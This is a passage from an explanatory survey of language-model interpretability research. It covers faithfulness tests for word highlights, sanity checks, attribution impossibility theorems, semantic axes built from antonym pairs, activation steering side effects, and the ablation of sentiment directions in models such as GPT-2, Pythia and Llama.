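| Integrated gradients | 31.8 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 |

Gradient times input, the basic highlighting method, was worse than choosing words at random, though it did better on a task with short made-up stories, scoring 19.7. Masking each word separately, the non-contrastive version of the erasure that Yin and Neubig used on GPT-2, scored high, which isn't surprising because it resembles the test. The top method searches directly for the best possible test score. Contrast-CAT's filter does something similar, but here the classifier has at least learned to handle masked text.

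Han and colleagues used ready-made classifiers from a public collection, and there is little reason to think these classifiers had learned to cope with missing words. The scores may therefore reflect both the lost evidence and the damage that deletion does to the text, and readers can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

### A definition that depends on training

In 2026, the AI company Guide Labs made familiarity with deletion part of the definition of faithfulness. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an explanation is faithful for a given set of changes to the input or hidden states if it meets two conditions:

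- *Agreement*: its scores predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance.
- *Validity*: the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the states that the changes produce.

If "slow" has a score of 1.3 and the tolerance is 0.2, masking it must lower the logit by between 1.1 and 1.5. This is stricter than the usual deletion test, which depends only on how the words are ranked. The company's language model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masking because it was trained by filling in masked tokens.

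Under this definition, deleting words can't establish that a highlight is faithful for an ordinary classifier, however well the scores predict the result. That seems too strong if faithfulness means accurately describing what a model does, as it does for Jacovi and Goldberg, because an erratic response to "The film is very" is still something the classifier does. The condition makes more sense for someone who wants to know what "slow" contributes to normal reviews, since they can learn little about that from a response to gibberish.

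Training on masked text doesn't remove every ambiguity either. A model that has learned to fill gaps may predict from "The film is very" that the missing word is probably an adjective of praise or blame, and favor one of the two. Masking then measures the difference between the actual word and the model's prediction.

A deletion test can also give importance to words that aren't themselves evidence for the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer but help a model interpret other inputs. Suppose that reviews of *The Great Escape* are no better or worse than average. A classifier that treats "great" as praise can improve by learning to discount it next to "Escape". Deleting "Escape" will then raise the positive score, so a deletion test will confirm that the word matters. The paper lists SHAP, integrated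 gradients and a form of deletion test among the methods that give importance to such variables. This is a mistake only if the highlight is supposed to show what makes a review positive, rather than what the classifier uses.

### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the network instead of the text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the highlights at each stage. If a highlight stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

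Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the maps that gradient times input and integrated gradients produced for a picture of a bird still looked like a bird, but the signed ranking of the pixels no longer resembled the original. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

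Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) got a different result for text when they repeated the check on a BERT sentiment classifier in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. The typical similarity between the integrated-gradients highlights before and after randomisation was close to zero. They suggest that adding up the scores for all the numbers in a word's embedding cancels most of the pattern that comes from the input. However, their averages cover only ten sentences.

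Passing this check is weak evidence for a method, since one that turned the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass. Failing it can also be misleading, because the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that when pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did.

In a related check, Han and colleagues changed the label being explained instead of the weights. Raw attention ranked the words identically for both labels (a correlation of 1.00), so it can't explain why a review is negative rather than positive. Contrast-CAT's correlations were below 0.05 on all four sets of reviews. With only two labels, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so an ideal method should nearly reverse the order, giving a correlation near −1. The published "below 0.05" could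 mean that or a correlation near 0, which would be less impressive.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that highlights from some popular methods can be useless for predicting what a model will do when an input changes. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which scores an input by the average change in the output when that input is added to different combinations of the others.

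Two models that each take one number as input show the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A outputs the input unchanged. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But a slightly larger input would raise A's output and lower B's, and you can't tell from the score which will happen.

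The main theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. If their rule is guaranteed to detect a falling output at least 80% of the time, then for some models with a rising output it must also give a false alarm at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes a family of models flexible enough to bend between the input and the baseline, as neural networks can, and a baseline that isn't confined to the input's immediate neighbourhood. Because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network, and trained networks might be better behaved than that.

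Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at less extreme cases. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and half the time. In networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of these experiments used text.

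Given the theorems, it is risky to infer the effect of one change from a score that describes another. The theorems don't apply to Contrast-CAT, because its scores don't add up to a difference in output, but this is not an advantage. Nguyen also found that completeness and tests based on changing the input can give conflicting results about how good a highlight is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead of single inputs.

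Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. Testing what the classifier does when "slow" is deleted takes only one run.

### SHAP scores for features inside GPT-2

The same question arises when an explanation highlights parts of a hidden state instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of 32,768. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. It was right 76% of the time.

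They then computed SHAP scores for the probe and compared them with the effects of interventions in GPT-2. For each of 116 features, they increased its activation at the last word and measured how much the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" (the first minus the second) changed.

| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
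| SHAP, averaged over sentences | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP partly predicted how much a feature would matter, but not whether it would favour "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's weights partly predicted which word a feature would favour, but not how much it would matter. Only the correlations of 0.256 and 0.410 were statistically significant. With a more complex probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none of them predicted which word a feature would favour, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

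The failure on direction may say more about averaging than about SHAP. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the background sentences)

Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets of sentences at random from the same data, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and its sign largely random. Multiplying the weight by this difference therefore largely randomizes the direction the weight indicated. SHAP scores for single sentences matched the direction of the effect somewhat better. Among the features active in a sentence, their average correlation with it was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

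SHAP also explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test if GPT-2 doesn't use the features as the probe does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because people usually present such scores as explanations of the language model.

In a final experiment, they edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance. Yet GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" still shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, a deleted word may have had an effect even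 when no single feature responds to its deletion.

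## Antonym pairs as scales inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed needed labelled film reviews to train their sentiment probe, but researchers can build a semantic axis from antonym pairs alone. They can therefore build one for softness, speed or danger as easily as one for sentiment.

### From a questionnaire to word vectors

The idea comes from psychology. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on seven-point scales between opposites, such as soft and hard. Osgood found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). For example, people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, so the second rating adds little to the first.

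Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, applied this to Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The vectors they used had 300 numbers, none with an obvious meaning. They took 1,468 pairs of antonyms and subtracted the vectors in each pair to get a direction, d. They then looked for scores, e, that rebuild a word's vector from these directions:

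v = e₁ × d₁ + e₂ × d₂ + … + e₁₄₆₈ × d₁₄₆₈

Each score places the word on one scale. In their illustration, "Alaska" scores higher on cold–hot than on hard–soft.

Text classifiers did about as well with POLAR's scores as with the original vectors. This is weak evidence that the antonyms matter, because scores on 1,468 random directions would also contain all the information in the vector. A test with people is better evidence. For each of 100 words, three people saw POLAR's five highest-scoring scales mixed with five from the lower half of its ranking, and chose the five that best described the word. Their most popular choice was one of POLAR's five 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Beyond the top two or three scales, people didn't agree much with POLAR or with one another.

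Fixed vectors are a problem for words with several meanings. "Right" has only one vector, although its opposite may be "wrong" or "left". *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses BERT instead, because its hidden states depend on the sentence. For each sense of a word, Engler and colleagues took example sentences from the dictionary database WordNet, averaged the word's hidden states, and subtracted the average for the opposite sense. "Coal" and "snow" are far apart on the resulting black–white scale for colour, but both are near the middle of the one for ethnicity. Other scores were odd, such as "doctor" being strongly "guilty" on the innocent–guilty scale. Engler and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more stories about guilty doctors than about innocent ones.

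Antonyms can also have very similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, so subtracting one from the other leaves little. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) used BERT's hidden states in context partly to reduce this problem.

### 360 words on 32 scales

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Austin Kozlowski and Andrei Boutyline built such scales in the middle layers of larger models and compared them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey repeated a 1958 study with the same 360 words and 20 scales, and added scales for social attributes, such as free–unfree. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline used 32 of the survey's scales.

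To get a vector for a word such as "piano", they gave the model four short prompts. One says "Tell me about piano", two ask for associations with the word, and one asks for a definition and supplies the start of the answer. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each prompt, and then averaged the four results. They did the same for ten pairs of antonyms per scale, such as good–bad and great–terrible, and calculated

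axis = (1/10) × Σⱼ (positive antonymⱼ − negative antonymⱼ)

A word's position on the scale is its projection onto this axis:

position of w = (w · axis) ÷ length of axis

Suppose each hidden state has two entries and a scale is built from two antonym pairs. If "beautiful" minus "ugly" is (2, 1) and "lovely" minus "hideous" is (2, −1), the axis is their average, (2, 0). The second entries cancel because they have opposite signs. If "piano" has the hidden state (1.5, 4), its position on the scale is 1.5.

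Kozlowski and Boutyline mainly used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They used layer 8 of the small model, about 30% of the way through, and layer 40 of the large one, halfway through. They chose these layers because preliminary tests had shown clear structure there, so the match with people may be weaker at other layers.

### How closely the scales match people's ratings

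The correlation between a word's position on a scale and its average human rating was above 0.8 on the best scales and above 0.3 on the worst. The small model did slightly better than the large one. Results were similar with two Qwen3 models, with each of the four prompts, and with the last token's hidden state instead of the average. A few of the 360 words, such as "soft", are themselves the end of a scale, but there are too few to explain the match.

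The weakest scales may be the ones whose antonym pairs point in different directions. In earlier work on ordinary word embeddings, Boutyline and Ethan Johnston found that the best guide to a scale's accuracy is how parallel its pairs are (quoted in Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*). The Llama study doesn't report how parallel the pairs are in its 32 scales.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also compared the scales with one another. If people who rate things as beautiful also tend to rate them as soft, the two axes should point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for axes that point the same way and 0 for axes at right angles. Across all pairs of scales, the cosines closely followed the correlations between the survey ratings.

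They then used principal components analysis, a method for finding a few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first three components accounted for over 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the small model and over 33% in the large one. If the axes were all at right angles to one another, three components would account for 3/32, or about 9%. When they analysed the positions of the 360 words instead of the axes, the first three components accounted for over 70%. The first component was evaluation, as in Osgood's work. The second and third did not individually match those from the survey, but the three together spanned a similar space.

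The 9% is a weak baseline. Hidden states in language models vary much more along some directions than others, so the differences between arbitrary words would probably overlap too. Axes built from random word pairs would show how much of the 33% or 45% depends on the words being opposites. The match between the cosines and the survey is harder to explain this way, because there is no reason to expect random pairs to reproduce the associations people make between scales.

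So the hidden states contain information about these properties that a simple projection can recover. It is less clear how much the network had to learn to encode it.

### What counting words can explain

GloVe and Word2Vec learn only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result about such embeddings. In the ideal case, the dot product of the vectors for words w and a is approximately

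w · a ≈ log[P(w, a) ÷ (P(w) × P(a))]

where P(w, a) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P(w) and P(a) are their separate probabilities. Subtracting the same expression for an antonym b gives the word's position on the scale, apart from the division by length:

w · (a − b) ≈ log[P(w, a) ÷ P(a)] − log[P(w, b) ÷ P(b)]

Suppose "piano" occurs near "beautiful" three times as often as chance would predict, and near "ugly" half as often as chance would predict. Its score on the scale is then log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. A high score means only that a word occurs near "beautiful" more than near "ugly", after allowing for how common those two words are.

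Scales built from antonym pairs can reproduce many human judgements. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used GloVe to place words on scales for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size and cities by cost. Correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. As a control, they shuffled the words' positions 10,000 times, and 31 of the 52 real scales did significantly better than the shuffled ones. Using only one end of each scale, instead of subtracting one antonym from the other, lowered the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.18 or to zero, depending on the end. Joseph and Morgan (2020) likewise found that word embeddings reflect survey data about kinds of people on 17 dimensions, though much better for gender than for race.

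An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), used the vectors that language models look up for each token before the first layer runs. It included 301 of the same 360 words.

| Study | Vectors | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand and colleagues | GloVe | −0.15 to 0.94 (median 0.47) |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Token embeddings of Gemma 3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
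| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Middle layers of Llama 3 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 |

The rows use different words, scales and models, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the layers add. But most of the agreement with people's ratings seems to be available without the layers. Llama 3's token embeddings matched those ratings somewhat less well than Gemma 3's, so its layers may have helped more.

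Word counts can explain more elaborate patterns too. The months of the year form a circle in the hidden states of language models, and Karkada and colleagues derive that circle from how often two months occur together, which depends on the time between them. The circle remained in word embeddings even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a similar explanation for categories such as animals and plants. They conclude that a hierarchy in a model's vectors need not reflect any mechanism for handling hierarchies.

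This explains where a pattern could come from, but it doesn't show whether a network uses it. A language model may well have learned a beauty scale from word counts and come to rely on it.

A better test of presence would measure whether Llama's hidden states match people's ratings better than simpler word vectors do. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used similar controls for a related question in *From Associations to Activations*. For each of 5,000 nouns, they had eight language models choose the two most closely related words from a set of 16, then used the choices to predict which nouns have similar hidden states. The choices improved the predictions even after accounting for FastText (another set of fixed word vectors), BERT and the average of the other models. Kozlowski and Boutyline report no such comparison, so their correlations can't separate what Llama computes from what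 fixed word vectors already contain.

### Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful"

To find out whether the axes affect the output, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model whether it associates a word more with one antonym or the other, such as "soft" or "hard". They supplied the start of the answer, "I find piano to be more", and converted the logits of the two antonyms into probabilities. Then they repeated the question while adding another axis, such as ugly–beautiful, to the hidden state of "piano":

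w′ = w + α × ‖w‖ × f

Here f is the axis scaled to length 1, ‖w‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α is 0.33, so the push is a third as long as the hidden state. Larger pushes risked making the output incoherent. The researchers steered only the tokens of the word being rated, which appears once in the question and once in the answer, so the push affects the word the model is about to produce only indirectly.

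The study tested every word on every scale while steering the model along each of the other 31 axes, in both directions, for a total of about 714,000 steered answers per model. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" tends to make the model call it "soft" as well, an effect the study calls spillover. Spillover was larger between axes that were more closely aligned.

The geometry makes some of this unavoidable. If g is a second axis of length 1, pushing a word a distance s along f changes its position on g by

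s × (f · g) = s × cosine of the angle between f and g

In the toy example, the beauty axis is (2, 0). If the softness axis is (3, 4), the cosine between the two is 0.6. Moving "piano" from (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4) then raises its beauty by 1 and its softness by 0.6, from 4.1 to 4.7. The softness change equals the beauty change times the cosine, which is true for any two vectors. In the experiment, the model's answers also change with the word's positions on these axes, which is evidence that later layers respond to those positions.

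Using both directions also provides a partial control. Kozlowski and Boutyline reverse the sign of the effect when they push the other way, so the average is

spillover = ½ × [p(soft) after pushing towards "beautiful" − p(soft) after pushing towards "ugly"]

If any large disturbance made the model favour "soft", that effect would cancel out, and so would a constant preference for whichever answer the question names first.

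The experiment included no controls that steered with random directions of the same length or steered a different word in the question. The second control matters because adding the difference between "beautiful" and "ugly" to a hidden state may be a little like inserting the word "beautiful" into the prompt. The model might then answer "soft" because the two words go together, without rating the piano. If steering the word "associate" had the same effect, we would learn little from the scale about how the model represents pianos.

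Even with these controls, the test would show that the model responds to the axis when someone adds it, but not whether the model normally depends on it. Testing that would require removing the axis during an ordinary task, as others have done with sentiment.

### Why the larger model moved less

Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the direct effect of steering a scale, such as pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" and asking whether it is beautiful or ugly, was also about ten times weaker than in the small model. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general, not that its scales are more separate. The comparison supports this, since more separate scales would have reduced spillover without weakening the direct effect.

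Some of the resistance may come from measuring effects in percentage points. As with the occupation classifier, the same change in a logit gap looks smaller when the model already gives its answer a high probability. In the smallest Qwen3 model, many effects appeared close to zero until the researchers measured them in logits. They don't report the same check for the large Llama. The large model may also have already passed on the information it needed about "piano" before layer 40, where the steering took place.

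### What else a scale carries

An axis that changes softness as well as beauty represents more than beauty. Kozlowski and Boutyline see this overlap as meaningful, because people make the same associations. They draw on an old argument that overlapping representations let a neural network generalise. For example, a network that learns that something is kind can predict that it is also soft.

In the earlier study, Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which evens out the variation across all directions and so reduces the overlap between scales. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap therefore helps the scales agree with people, but most of the agreement remained after whitening.

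None of this shows that the axes are named accurately. The ugly–beautiful axis might consist mostly of bad–good, with only a small part that concerns beauty. Many of the 32 axes could have the same problem, since evaluation dominates them. One could test this by projecting the bad–good axis out of the ugly–beautiful one and steering with what remains. If "piano" still became more beautiful without becoming better, it would be reasonable to call the remainder a beauty axis. Without a test like this, there isn't enough evidence to say that the model has a direction for beauty.

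The link between spillover and angle may also be weaker outside word ratings. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 kinds of behaviour, such as thoroughness and conciseness, in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed the scores by about 0.007, so the side effects didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

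Yet the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two is steered, while the side effects often differ. In one of the Gemma models, steering towards thoroughness made the answers express more uncertainty, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. Of the pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like these.

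The two results could both be right because the experiments differ. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered one word and measured a choice between two others, while Ong and colleagues steered every token and scored whole answers, in which a change in length or detail can affect many behaviours at once. Ong and colleagues also found that directions closer to the one for refusing requests did not have larger effects on refusal, so anyone using angles as a safety check cannot rely on a wide angle to mean that steering will leave a model's refusals unchanged.

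## The sentiment direction and what happens when it is removed

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models normally depend on a direction for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they looked for a single direction, then swapped or removed it while the models judged film reviews. They used the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, and two Pythia models from 2023, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. All three are far weaker than current models.

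### Five ways to find the direction

The experiment began with a review template that has two gaps. A positive version reads "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and a negative version might replace "incredible" with "horrible" and "enjoyed" with "hated". The model should continue the first with a word like "great" and the second with a word like "terrible". The rest of the review never changes, so differences in topic or sentence structure can't explain the result.

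Tigges and colleagues took the hidden states of the adjectives and used five methods to get a direction from them. They then ran the model on one text and changed only its position along the direction, to match that of a text with the opposite sentiment:

h′ = h + (d · h_other − d · h) × d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1. If d is (1, 0), a hidden state of (−2, 5) combined with one of (3, 4) becomes (3, 5), so only its first entry changes.

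The table shows how often this swap reversed Pythia-1.4b's preference between positive and negative answers, at the layer where each method worked best. The real phrases come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people labelled for sentiment.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Toy reviews reversed | Real phrases reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
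| Mean difference | Subtracts the average negative adjective from the average positive one | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | Trains a linear classifier and takes its weights | 86% | 17% |
| K-means | Sorts the adjectives into two clusters without labels and subtracts their centres | 73% | 15% |
| Principal components | Takes the line along which the adjectives vary most | 73% | 12% |
| Distributed alignment search | Adjusts the direction until swapping along it changes the answer as much as possible | 100% | 54% |
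| Random direction | | 0% | 1% |

In GPT-2's first layer, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate the same direction. But all five come from the same few dozen adjectives, so they would also reflect any other difference between the two lists.

Distributed alignment search has an unfair advantage on the toy reviews because it is trained to do what the test measures. Contrast-CAT's filter had the same problem. The real phrases are a better test because the search never used them, and it still reversed three times as many answers on them as any other method. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search may overfit, or push hidden states to values they wouldn't normally take. The simpler methods are less likely to do this, but they usually failed to reverse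 the answer on real text.

### Removing it from every word, then only from commas

For the removal test, Tigges and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8b on Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma. They kept only the reviews the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then used the same projection as amnesic probing to remove the sentiment direction that distributed alignment search had found, and they did this for every token at every layer.

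Removing the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. The gap between the logits for the right and wrong answers shrank by 71%. Removing random directions changed either measure by less than 1%.

Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and nearly half of the loss from removing it everywhere. The logit gap shrank by 18%, about a quarter of its fall when the direction was removed everywhere, so the commas play a smaller role by this measure.

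They also replaced each comma's entire hidden state with the average for commas, which lowered performance by 19 points. Removing one direction therefore lowered performance almost as much as removing everything that distinguishes one comma from another. For this task, most of what the commas contribute seems to lie along that direction.

The comma result is better evidence that the model uses stored sentiment than the result of removing the direction at every token. Removing it at every token also changes the hidden state of the last one, where the model is about to write "Positive" or "Negative", so the removal could suppress those answers whatever the earlier hidden states contain. The hidden state of a comma in the middle of a review can affect the answer only if later tokens use it.

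### Following one opinion through a sentence

A second set of texts shows where the information goes. One begins "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", then says that Mary loves parties. Both are invited to a gala, and the text ends "John feels very". Pythia-2.8b has to predict either "excited" or "nervous" as the next word.

By tracing its attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), Tigges and colleagues found roughly this route:

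1. The hidden state of the comma after "John hates parties" takes up the information that John dislikes them.
2. Some heads copy information from that comma to the second "John" and to "feels".
3. Later heads copy it from there to "very", where the model scores the next word.

One experiment measured how much the commas contributed to the logit gap by swapping in information from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention pattern fixed. Swapping the phrases and their commas reduced the gap by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas, which summarise those words, reduced it by 37%.

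Swapping the full stops had a larger effect, relative to swapping the phrases, when more text followed each opinion. The ratio of the two effects was 0.29 in versions with a full stop after the opinion, and 1.15 when 22 tokens about hats and bicycles followed.

This complicates the interpretation of word highlights. The comma's input embedding is the same in "John hates parties," and "John loves parties,", so the comma itself provides no evidence about John's feelings. If a researcher replaces "hates" with "loves", the highlight falls on "hates". That correctly shows where the information came from, but not that part of it is later stored at the comma.

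A score for a hidden state measures something different from a score for the input word below it, even though software displays both as a colour on the same word. Contrast-CAT adds up scores from every layer at each word's position, so it could highlight a comma whose hidden state carries sentiment from the words before it. A reader would probably dismiss that highlight as noise or conclude that the model relies on punctuation. Deleting the comma wouldn't settle the matter, because the network might then gather the same information at "and".

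Models differ in how much information they gather at punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set hidden states to zero in three models they had trained on short logic puzzles. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. This was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma.

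The GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds. Each puzzle ends with a question, and a swap at the question mark alone was enough in those five layers, presumably because the network produces its answer from that last token. A swap at the first full stop, early in the puzzle, is more informative. It often made GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model answer according to the other puzzle, with the effect peaking at layer 4, but it hardly affected Gemma. These tests used logic puzzles, so they don't show whether Gemma stores sentiment at commas.

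### Is it the model's concept of sentiment?

The fact that removing this direction hurts the model's performance may not show that the direction is its concept of sentiment, partly because a random direction is a weak control. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a random direction usually captures very little of their variation, so removing it barely changes anything.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models and removed all of them while the models classified tweets. They compared this with removing the same number of random dimensions. Then they scaled down the emotion removal for each text so that it changed the hidden states only as much as the random removal did.

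| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, emotion directions fully removed | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Tweets, random directions fully removed | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tweets, extra loss from emotions after matching | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Film reviews, extra loss from emotions after matching | 0.7 | 0.6 |

After matching, the effects on tweets were still statistically significant, but those on film reviews were not once Khan and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Much of the apparent damage could therefore come from the size of the change. But the matched test is also very strict. Judging by the average sizes they report, the matched change was only about 40% as large as the full removal in the smaller model and 20% as large in the larger one. A change that small would be expected to cause only a small loss, even if the model depended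 on the emotions.

The emotion directions also contained 41% to 67% of a sentiment direction built from labelled examples, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. If removing an emotion direction lowers accuracy, the cause may be the sentiment it contains. Likewise, the direction that Tigges and colleagues removed may contain something broader or narrower than sentiment. They suspect that it could split into several more specific directions, and they leave open whether it is universal or only the main thing that different sentiment tasks share.

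They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is charge and y is sentiment, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. Subtracting the negative from the positive leaves 2y, so the charge cancels out. The same hidden states fit either one scale from bad to good or separate directions for good and bad, and subtraction can't distinguish the two.

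A direction can also carry unexpected content. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the anger direction is linked to closing quotation marks in all eight models tested, perhaps because angry characters in stories tend to speak. Removing emotion directions from story-writing models reduced emotional vocabulary by 17% on average, but the share of stories judged to express the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Counting emotional words would therefore overstate how well the removal worked.

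The sentiment direction does better on negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" start out negative in GPT-2 but become positive after several layers. Across 27 such examples, 78% to 100% of the negated words changed sign between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method used to find the direction. A fixed list of good and bad words couldn't produce this change. A stricter test would also follow "fail" and "doubt" through sentences without a negation, to check whether they stay negative.

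The direction also transfers to some new kinds of text. The K-means version, built from adjectives, sorted unseen adjectives and verbs almost perfectly in most layers of GPT-2. For adverbs, in sentences about how a traveller walked, it did no better than chance on the input embeddings, reached 84% accuracy at layer 6, and fell to 32% by the last layer. So the layers add something that the adjectives' embeddings don't supply, but a direction that works in one layer may be useless or even backwards in another.

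### Directions from matched stories

A pair of adjectives carries little context, so researchers in 2026 often start from whole sentences or stories that differ in one respect. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, from compassion to reward hacking (earning credit for a task without really doing it).

Each concept was paired with an opposite, and a sentence or two was written to explain the contrast. A language model then invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for the concept and one for its opposite, with the same characters and course of events. Repeating this in five languages and ten genres, with two story-writing models, produced about two million stories for roughly $500. The concept's direction is the average hidden state of its stories minus the average for its opposite.

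The choice of opposite affects a direction in much the same way that the choice of foil affects a contrastive explanation. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that subtracting the average of many other emotions from "calm" gives a direction that runs mostly from bad to good, because most of the other emotions are unpleasant. Subtracting "anxious" instead gives something closer to calmness. They therefore treat a direction as defined by the pair rather than by the concept.

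Their results also show that a direction can classify stories well and still depend heavily on which stories were used to build it. Directions built from eight stories for a concept and eight for its opposite had a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories. AUROC is the chance that a story for the concept scores higher than one for its opposite. Yet two directions built from different sets of eight stories per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.99.

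Directions built with one language, genre or story-writing model left out still separated the stories from the left-out group almost perfectly, with typical AUROCs of at least 0.993. This rules out many accidents of wording but not all, because both story-writing models were given the same instructions and may share clichés about, for example, honest people.

To find examples in real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched samples of 128,000 chats and 128,000 web texts. Another language model checked the top 128 candidates for each side of each concept. It confirmed at least one example for every concept and at least 64 for about nine in ten concepts. These counts show that the directions can be used to find examples, but the counts should be compared with a baseline. Almost any text is either formal or casual, so even a random selection would contain many examples of that contrast.

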